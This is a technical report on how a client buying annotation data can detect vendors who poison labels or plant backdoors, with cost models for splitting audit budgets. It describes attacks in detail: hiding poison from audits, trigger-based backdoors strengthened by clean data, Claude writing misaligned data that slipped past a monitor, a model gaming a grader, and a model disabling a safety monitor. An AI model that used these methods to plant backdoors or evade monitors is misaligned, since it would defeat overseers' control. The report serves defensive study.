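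An attacker that knew about the class-average audit could hide from it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker avoid labels that this audit would flag, the audit found only 1.4% of the false labels, while the cruder neighbor-counting audit found 58.5% of them. But hiding made the attack much weaker. After the defender deleted 5% of the data, the model classified only 14–24% of dogs as cats, down from the original 95%. The deletion accounted for just four or five points of that drop. Dey and Islam's attacker could choose which labels to change but not what to change them to, so an attacker that could choose both might do better.

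A client that buys preference pairs can learn from this not to judge a vendor's labels with a model trained on those labels. The prediction models described earlier already avoid this. But Dey and Islam tested only CIFAR-10, where DINOv2's features alone were enough to classify 96% of the images correctly. Preference pairs would be harder to judge, because honest annotators often label similar pairs differently.

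The client also shouldn't choose an audit by its detection score (AUROC), because AUROC covers the whole ranking and the client deletes only the few items at the top. In the dog attack, a standard method called Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack still worked 67% of the time after Confident Learning, compared with 26% after the class-average audit.

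### Cheap label flipping in preference data

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked how few preference labels an attacker has to reverse. They started with an existing attack that reverses 5% of labels to make chatbots wordier, then looked for a smaller set of reversals that would have the same effect on the reward model. Such a set often exists because a reward model scores answers using a limited number of features. If there are many more labeled pairs of answers than features, quite different sets of reversals can have the same effect on the model.

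The reduction was greater in larger datasets. With about 74,000 pairs, the attacker needed 8–13% fewer reversals, and with about 161,000 it needed 20–30% fewer. A dataset of about 3,800 pairs allowed no reduction, because it had fewer training pairs than the models had features. The reduced attacks were sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, the original attack made one model's answers 55% longer, while the reduced attack made them 27% longer.

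If a client splits its data equally among five vendors, the original attack requires one vendor to reverse 25% of its labels. An attack that needs 30% fewer reversals lowers this to 17.5%. If honest labels disagree with the client's on 20% of pairs, the client must then audit about 100 pairs instead of about 50, which is still feasible.

Splitting the order may reduce the saving. In Kusaka and colleagues' simulations, savings appeared once there were roughly five times as many pairs as features. One of their models has 4,096 features, so a vendor with 20,000 pairs would be at that boundary, while a vendor with all 100,000 would be far above it. They did not test this inference from their results, and their theory assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset.

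Backdoors can need far fewer pairs. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the conference version of the work on influential pairs described earlier, also tried to find the 0.5–5% of pairs they had poisoned. They borrowed three methods that had worked on images:

- The first looks for poisoned items that stand apart in the model's features. The poisoned pairs didn't stand apart, even when they made up 5% of the data.
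- The second groups pairs by how they change the model during training. The only groups made up mostly of poisoned pairs contained between one and five pairs each.
- The third removes the pairs whose recorded labels the model finds most surprising. This missed most of the poison. Removing the least surprising pairs caught 60% of the poisoned pairs that the attacker had chosen for their influence, but it missed most of those chosen in other ways.

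Pathmanathan and colleagues ran these tests on models trained on the poisoned pairs, the setting where Dey and Islam found detection weakest. Detection might work better with features from a model that never saw the labels, but neither group tried this on preference data.

The attacker added this backdoor's trigger to the prompts, so a client that wrote the prompts could find it with a much simpler check, by comparing the returned file with its own copy. Pathmanathan and colleagues stress the need to protect prompts from tampering. With that protection, a dishonest vendor could use only triggers that already occur in the client's prompts, although the three checks can miss those too.

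### Correct-label poison that needs clean data

Clarke and colleagues, who ran the bird-name experiment from the first section, found that adding clean examples could bring out a backdoor in several other settings. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

Each experiment had the same basic design. The researchers chose a trait, such as answering in German, and a trigger, usually the name "Michael" in the user's prompt. The poisoned examples contained the trigger and came from a source connected with the trait. The clean examples involved the same kind of task but had neither the trigger nor that connection. The researchers trained one set of models on only the poisoned examples and another on a mix of poisoned and clean ones, then asked both sets unrelated questions with and without the trigger.

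In the German experiment, they instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. They trained fresh copies of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copies never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. Models trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

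Extra training doesn't explain this. The researchers trained a model on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, and it gave no German answers. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4%. When they kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the mix, the rate peaked at 59% with 30% poison and was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

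A second experiment involved harmful behavior. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion for grading its work, under a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that said its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. After training on the poison alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the grading prompt was present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When poison made up 20% of the mixture, the rate rose to 15.7%, but it was only 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. (An auditor might well reject these poisoned examples, since the cheating is visible. The number lists would give an auditor nothing to reject.)

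#### Why clean data can help the attacker

In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together. The model could connect German with number lists or with Michael, and training favors number lists because the task takes up much more of each example than the name. The trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, which has no number lists. The clean examples contain number lists without Michael or German, so only the name can explain the German in the poisoned examples.

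Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

L is the share of the trait that the trained model shows when the trigger is present. nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task, and c represents how hard it is to connect the trait with the trigger. c is much larger than a because the trigger is a name, which is a very small feature.

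Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the formula gives L = 3% with no clean examples, 37% with 1,000, 69% with 10,000 and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3% regardless of the amount.

The experiments broadly fit this pattern. The German disappeared when general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists. When they replaced only half of the lists, the rate fell from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on who had written the replacement answers. The effect also needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists.

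The formula can't explain why a second small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German when trained on 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. The training algorithm also mattered, and a simpler one prevented the German answers entirely.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the effect would be as strong in a commercial model. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and data they built for the purpose, and they nearly always trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When they trained all of Gemma's weights, the backdoor appeared but had usually vanished by the end of training. They didn't test full training of larger models.

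### One vendor's style as the trigger

Clarke and colleagues' results suggest a risk for a client that mixes several vendors' demonstrations, although they didn't study annotation vendors. A vendor that writes both prompts and answers leaves marks on them, such as a standard greeting or a fixed question template. These marks appear throughout that vendor's data and nowhere else, much as "Michael" did. If that vendor's examples also carry a hidden trait, its style could become the trigger, and the honest vendors' demonstrations could supply the contrast that makes the backdoor work.

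If five vendors share the work equally, a dishonest one supplies 20% of the data, which is close to the shares at which the effect peaked in the two experiments. Dividing the work by specialty could be worse, because the subject might then be the trigger. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar concern about training one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of those models had an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only in that specialty.

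The client can't assume that honest vendors' data will dilute a dishonest vendor's poison. That's no reason to use only one vendor, since a dishonest one could write the clean examples itself.

The risk is smaller if the vendor's style appears only in its answers. In these experiments the trigger was in the prompt, and a backdoor matters only if real users' prompts set it off. A vendor that answers prompts supplied by the client has much less control over whether that happens.

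Probably none of the three checks would help. The client's auditors and raters at other vendors would approve each demonstration. Comparing vendors' writing might well reveal the template, but honest vendors have templates too, so finding one wouldn't show that a vendor is dishonest.

### Traits hidden in harmless-looking text

The German experiment is an example of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. In the original work, which Clarke and colleagues summarize, Cloud and others used number lists to pass on a preference for owls. They found that this worked only if both models started from the same initial model. A vendor would therefore need access to the model the client plans to train, which is easy if the client starts from a public model and much harder otherwise.

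Mixing in other data can protect against subliminal learning when the poison has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and others in which the trait almost disappeared when 25% of the data came from a model without it. A client with five vendors would usually get 80% of its data from vendors other than the dishonest one. Clarke and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. When they removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. Mixing deliveries seems to weaken a hidden trait that has no trigger, but it can strengthen one that does.

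*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes how text that looks ordinary, unlike lists of numbers, can carry a chosen bias past both human inspectors and automated safety filters. A biased model writes the text, as in Draganov and colleagues' attack.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a safety screen more directly. They asked Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alarming a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor, and it succeeded given enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behavior in fiction and role-play.

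The contest deliberately favored the attackers, since the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defenses and an outside vendor normally couldn't practice against it. But a client could unintentionally give a vendor practice by running each delivery through its monitor and sending back the items that fail. The client should keep those failures to itself, as it should with audit results. It could also audit fiction and role-play separately, because auditors tend to forgive dark material in a story, and asking whether a story is well written won't reveal what a model would learn from it.

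### What a client could try

Clarke and colleagues suggest standardizing the data before mixing it, by removing templates and other features that identify its source, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is that the German backdoor disappeared when they removed the names. However, they already knew the names were the trigger, and a client would have to guess which features matter.

The client can look for leftover features by training a classifier to predict which vendor wrote each demonstration. If it still predicts well after the client has cleaned up the text, something specific to each vendor remains. This method is also untested, and a client may never get the classifier's accuracy down to chance, because people at different companies write differently. The client should use a separate file for the vendor tags recommended earlier, because a tag in the training text would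 itself be a feature that perfectly identifies one vendor's data.

The client should also test a model trained on the full mixture. Ordinary questions wouldn't contain the trigger, so the client could also put unrelated questions into each vendor's usual template and see whether the answers change. These prompts wouldn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the grading experiment, a prompt that only resembled the trigger produced 9.5% misaligned answers, compared with 5.0% from the untrained model. If the client already knew the 5% figure, it would need about 180 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

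If a test finds suspicious behavior, the client can use its tags to retrain the model several times, leaving out one vendor's data each time. The behavior should fade when the guilty vendor's data is missing. It might also fade without an honest vendor's data if that data supplied the contrast, so this test could point to the wrong company. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the client could tell a guilty vendor from an honest one by keeping the suspect's data and replacing the other vendors' data with different clean examples of the same task. Nobody seems to have tried either test on annotation vendors.

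Automated audits of the finished model have caught some obvious sabotage. In one case Anthropic describes, an auditor asked a model to repair an AI safety monitor that kept crashing, and the model disabled all of the monitor's misalignment detection. Anthropic says the main limitation of this work is its focus on overt sabotage, and a carefully planted backdoor would be less obvious.

Researchers are also trying to trace bad behavior back to the training data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines whether training on a harmful answer would change a model's weights in the same direction as the training examples that caused it. If that worked reliably, the client could add up the matches for each vendor. Pathmanathan and colleagues could not separate poisoned pairs from clean ones with a similar measure, which is a reason for caution, although they had no harmful answer to start from.

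A theoretical result gives some reassurance about triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if a trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, an attacker cannot make it impossible for others to work out, as a secret key in cryptography is meant to be. The attacker has to teach the rule to the model from a limited number of examples, and a defender with the same number of labeled examples could repeat that training and learn the same rule.

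Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic puzzle. The defender needs examples and has to know which of them set off the backdoor, and a client that has noticed nothing wrong has no such examples. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that tailor the training inputs to the secret rule, so it doesn't rule out every kind of hidden trigger that a vendor writing its own prompts might use.

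## What the defenses cost and how to divide a budget

A client could in principle send every item to all of its vendors and then have its own staff label everything again, but by then it would hardly need the vendors. With a limited budget, it has to decide how much of each defense to buy. The total cost is roughly

cost = M × c × [1 + q(k − 1)] + n × h + N × F

The client buys labels for M items at a price of c per label. Sending a share q of the items to k vendors instead of one multiplies the number of labels by 1 + q(k − 1). The client's staff label n audit items at a cost of h each. Each of the N vendors also adds a cost F, roughly the same for any order size, for work such as negotiating a contract.

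*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) sent 5% of its queries to five labelers each. The bracketed term is then 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2, so the overlap added 20% to the number of labels.

NVIDIA's bracket was between 3 and 5 because Wang and colleagues required three to five annotators for every item. All the annotators for a given item worked for the same vendor, so NVIDIA paid for overlapping labels that gave it no check on either vendor. A client that already buys several labels per item can divide them among vendors without buying more.

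### What a label costs

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prices a human preference label at about $1 to more than $10. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per pair. They divided what one 2022 project paid its crowdworkers by the number of examples it collected, so the estimate covers only annotators' pay. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair with a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators.

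Each usable label costs more than the price per label purchased, because clients throw some labels away. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgments for reasons such as failed attention checks. A client that paid for all 972 would have spent 18% more on each one it kept.

Experts cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. The job board page *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from AITraining.jobs, lists a median advertised rate of $50 an hour across 49 platforms in early December 2026. Workers earn these rates, and the client also pays the vendor's margin.

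The running example uses c = $2, an assumed price near the bottom of Lambert's range.

### How long the client's own labels take

The time an audit label takes depends mostly on how much there is to read. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), annotators labeled about 90 pairs of code samples an hour, or about six an hour when they also had to explain their choices in writing.

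In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared pieces of legal work written by a language model. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, which would cost $12.80 at $400 an hour. Comparisons in an audit would probably take longer, because each lawyer in the study made three comparisons among the same three documents and didn't have to read everything afresh. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took about seven minutes to compare two long answers to a difficult question.

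An audit is only useful if its labels are better than the vendor's, so the running example allows six minutes per pair. At $100 an hour for staff time, h is $10. The six minutes and the $100 are both assumptions.

### What each extra vendor adds

Nobody seems to have published a figure for F, but Tseng and colleagues list the work involved: choosing the vendor, agreeing on a contract, hiring annotators, and giving them access to the client's tools. The client also has to train each workforce and check its early work. *WebGPT* (2021), which used annotators from both Upwork and Surge AI, gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparison tasks themselves to see how often the annotators agreed with them.

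The running example assumes that setting up each vendor takes 100 hours of staff time, so F = $10,000. Five vendors then cost $50,000 before they label anything. That is tolerable when the labels cost $200,000, but a client that wanted only 5,000 pairs would spend five times as much on setting up five vendors as on labels.

Splitting an order may also raise c. If a vendor would have given a 10% discount on 100,000 pairs but not on 20,000, the client pays $20,000 more. Lambert notes that some vendors discount a client's first batch, which partly makes up for this. Lambert also notes that vendors serve clients with big budgets first. A client that splits one large order into five small ones might have to wait longer for all of them.

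Once the work begins, several vendors can be faster than one because they work in parallel, but the checks add some delay. Auditing 2,000 pairs at six minutes each takes 200 hours, or about a week for five people. The client also can't compare the vendors until all of them have delivered.

Using several vendors also exposes the client's confidential material to more companies. With five vendors, each sees only about a fifth of the prompts, but all of them need the full instructions and could leak them. Some prompts shouldn't go to any vendor. Tseng and colleagues say only full-time employees should handle personally identifiable information or other data restricted by law.

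### Whether the extra vendors are as good

A client that already uses the best vendor it can find may have to accept a worse one when it adds a second. The best measurements of how much annotation companies differ come from two studies of medical images led by Tim Rädsch of the German Cancer Research Center. The annotators outlined surgical instruments in video frames from keyhole operations.

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) compared four annotation companies with the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference. With the shortest instructions, the median score was 0.93 for the companies and 0.67 for Mechanical Turk, and the odds of a severe error, such as missing an instrument entirely, were about a tenth as high for a company's annotator as for a Mechanical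 Turk worker.

In the later study, *Quality Assured*, the companies also charged less than Mechanical Turk, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same images cost there. The most expensive company charged more than three times as much as the cheapest for the same work.

These companies were all experienced, international businesses, and a client that needs a fifth vendor may have to consider less established ones. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a page on AITraining.jobs, shows how widely vendors' pay varies. In December 2026, Surge AI was advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, while Volga Partners was advertising $24. Low pay is a reason to run a trial first, though it doesn't prove that the labels are poor.

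A weak vendor also makes an attack harder to see, because its honest mistakes raise the disagreement rate.

Better instructions are a cheap way to limit this problem. When Rädsch and colleagues added example pictures to the instructions, severe errors fell at all five providers, by a median of 34%. Adding more text without pictures made no significant difference. Paying for a vendor's internal review did much less. In *Quality Assured*, once annotators had the longer instructions, review left the median score unchanged at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. A dishonest vendor can also fake its own review, so a client that pays extra for one could spend the money on audits instead. (An outline of an instrument has a right answer. Internal review might do more, or less, for preference pairs.)

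### Three ways to spend $270,000

Suppose the client has $270,000 for its 100,000 pairs. It could spend the money in any of these ways:

| | Overlap plan | Audit plan | Split plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Vendor labels | 110,000 ($220,000) | 100,000 ($200,000) | 100,000 ($200,000) |
| Audit labels | none | 6,000 ($60,000) | 2,000 ($20,000) |
| Fixed costs | $50,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

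The overlap plan sends 10% of the pairs to two vendors each. The audit plan saves $40,000 by using a single vendor and spends it on checking that vendor. The split plan gives each pair to one of five vendors and audits 400 pairs from each vendor.

The next table gives the approximate chance that each plan catches one dishonest vendor. The vendor falsifies the same number of labels under every plan, so the client would end up with the same poisoned dataset. Each check has a 5% chance of flagging at least one honest vendor, so the threshold for each vendor is stricter when there are five. The last column gives the chance of catching the vendor by comparing label distributions across vendors, which the audit plan can't do because it has only one.

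| Attack | False labels | Overlap plan | Audit plan | Split plan | Comparing distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad tilt toward longer answers | 1,000 | 42% | 32% | 15% | 95% |
| Topical flipping (tea) | 400 | 99% | 50% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Trigger poisoning, unknown word | 100 | 2% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Correct-label poison | 0 | none | none | none | none |

For the tilt, the three plans count all conflicts, and the last column assumes the client knows from earlier orders that honest vendors differ by about one percentage point. If they differ by two points, 95% drops to about 35%. For topical flipping, the client checks 50 subjects of equal size without knowing which one the vendor has attacked, and the last column uses a prediction model that agrees with honest labels 75% of the time. The trigger figures are barely higher than the chance of flagging an honest vendor. (Correct-label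 poison mostly affects demonstrations, but the result there would be the same.)

Comparing distributions is better than the paid checks at catching the tilt, and at least as good at catching the tea labels. This is the main benefit of the $40,000 spent on four extra vendors. A client that audits can improve its odds of catching the tilt by counting how many conflicts go in each direction. If the client already suspects a preference for length, the audit plan and the split plan each catch the tilt about half the time.

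Another weakness of the audit plan is that the client must know very precisely how often an honest vendor would disagree with the client's staff. The table assumes a rate of 20%. If an honest vendor's true rate is 21%, an audit of 6,000 pairs wrongly flags it about 61% of the time. With five vendors, the client can estimate the honest rate from the other four.

However, a client with one vendor is less likely than a client with five to have hired a dishonest one. At the 2% risk per vendor assumed earlier, the chance of an undetected tilt is about 1.4% under the audit plan and 0.5% with five vendors and a comparison of distributions. For trigger poisoning, the audit plan does better, with a 1.9% chance compared with 9.4% for five vendors.

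For most clients, the split plan seems the best starting point, as long as they don't spread the audit evenly. Auditing the unusual combinations of vendor and subject might cost only $1,100. That leaves most of the audit money for random checks and for subjects where a mistake would be dangerous.

Whether to move some of that money into overlap depends on prices. A careful label from the client's staff is about three times as informative as a label from another vendor, but a shared pair tests two vendors at once. Audits are therefore better value for detecting random reversals only if an audit label (h) costs less than about 1.5 times as much as a vendor label (c). At $10 for an audit label and $2 for a vendor label, the ratio is five, so overlap is better value. If the vendors use expert annotators at $12.80 a label, a $10 audit label would be the better choice, provided the client has its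 own experts at that price. A client that doubts that most of its vendors are honest should pay for audits whatever the prices, because overlap can't help it.

### Language models as cheap auditors

A language model can label pairs for a small fraction of what a person costs. Banerjee and colleagues spent one to two cents per pair, which covered writing the conversation and both answers and judging them 32 times. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled about 26,000 TikTok comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, while human labels cost 8.3 cents each. At two cents a pair, a client could have a model check all 100,000 pairs for $2,000, the price of 200 audit labels from its staff.

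By some measures, the models judge as well as people. In a paper by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the authors judged 50 pairs of answers. They agreed with each other 80% of the time, and a small open model agreed with one 72% of the time and with the other 76%. On 50 pairs of summaries, the model agreed with each person more often than the two people agreed with each other.

The experiment with lawyers is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues generated legal documents at three levels of quality. The lawyers picked the document from the higher level in 67% of comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about equally well in a separate test. But the lawyers and the model often disagreed about individual tasks, and the correlation between their rankings of the three levels averaged only 0.375. A model can therefore be as accurate as experts overall and still poorly predict their judgment of a particular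 pair.

Agreement also depends on which people the client compares the model with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of the three experts but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of the five crowdworkers. The gap persisted with a much larger model. A client that audited with such a model could easily mistake an honest vendor with ordinary crowdworkers for a dishonest one.

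Using several models helps less than the number of votes suggests, because they share so many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs in a standard test, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The usual formula for the number of independent votes is

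effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models it gives 1.4. On pairs about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71%, and a majority vote was slightly worse, at 68%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a larger panel. Nine models judged how one sentence related to another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. A vendor can run the same models and look for sentence pairs where they favor the answer it wants to promote. It could put its false labels there, and the client's model would approve them.

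A model's judgment is therefore too weak as evidence to prove that a vendor is dishonest, but it can help the client choose which pairs to audit. A model can check every label, and unlike a comparison between vendors, it works even if the client has only one vendor or most of its vendors are dishonest. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the models' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. The client's audit labels can serve as these examples. To avoid showing its prompts to another company, the client can run an open model on its own computers.

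Some clients might replace the annotation vendor with a model, though they would then depend on that model. When Banerjee and colleagues trained small models to be helpful, a few hundred dollars' worth of model-generated data worked about as well as $13,000 of human data. But another language model judged the results, and it may have favored answers that resembled its own.

### Acting on a flag

If a check flags a vendor, the client can start by setting aside all of that vendor's data (quarantine). This takes minutes if the data is tagged by vendor, and the client can undo it if the vendor turns out to be honest.

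Training a small trial model without the suspect data is also cheap. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 math examples took about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. At that rate, five training runs that each leave out one vendor's 20,000 pairs would cost about $70. Preference training takes longer, but even ten times that amount would be less than the cost of 100 audit labels. Retraining a large commercial model costs far more, so the client should finish its checks before the main training run.

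New labels are usually the largest expense. Replacing one vendor's 20,000 labels at $2 each costs $40,000, twice the audit budget in the split plan, and may delay the project by weeks. The client could replace only the 400 tea labels for $800, but if it believes the vendor reversed those on purpose, it has no good reason to trust the other 19,600. It might do better to drop all 20,000 and train on the remaining 80,000 pairs.

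Before spending that much, the client should consider how likely it is that the vendor is honest. Suppose 2% of vendors are dishonest, and a check catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of honest vendors. Out of 1,000 vendors, it would flag 16 dishonest ones and 49 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged vendors would be honest.

If the honest vendors were flagged by chance, a second audit on fresh pairs with the same error rates would leave about 13 dishonest vendors and two or three honest ones, which is a large improvement. But a vendor flagged because its workforce is unusual would look unusual again. Wang and colleagues' two vendors produced clearly different label distributions with no sign of dishonesty, and more data would have made that difference more certain. So the client's staff have to read the pairs and decide whether the labels are defensible.

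A client that falsely accuses a good vendor can lose that vendor and the $10,000 it spent setting the vendor up. If the client withholds payment, it may face a legal dispute, and annotators who did nothing wrong may lose their wages. The client can lower these risks by writing a right to audit and a right to reject work that fails into every contract. It can then refuse a delivery for poor quality without proving that anyone meant to poison the data.
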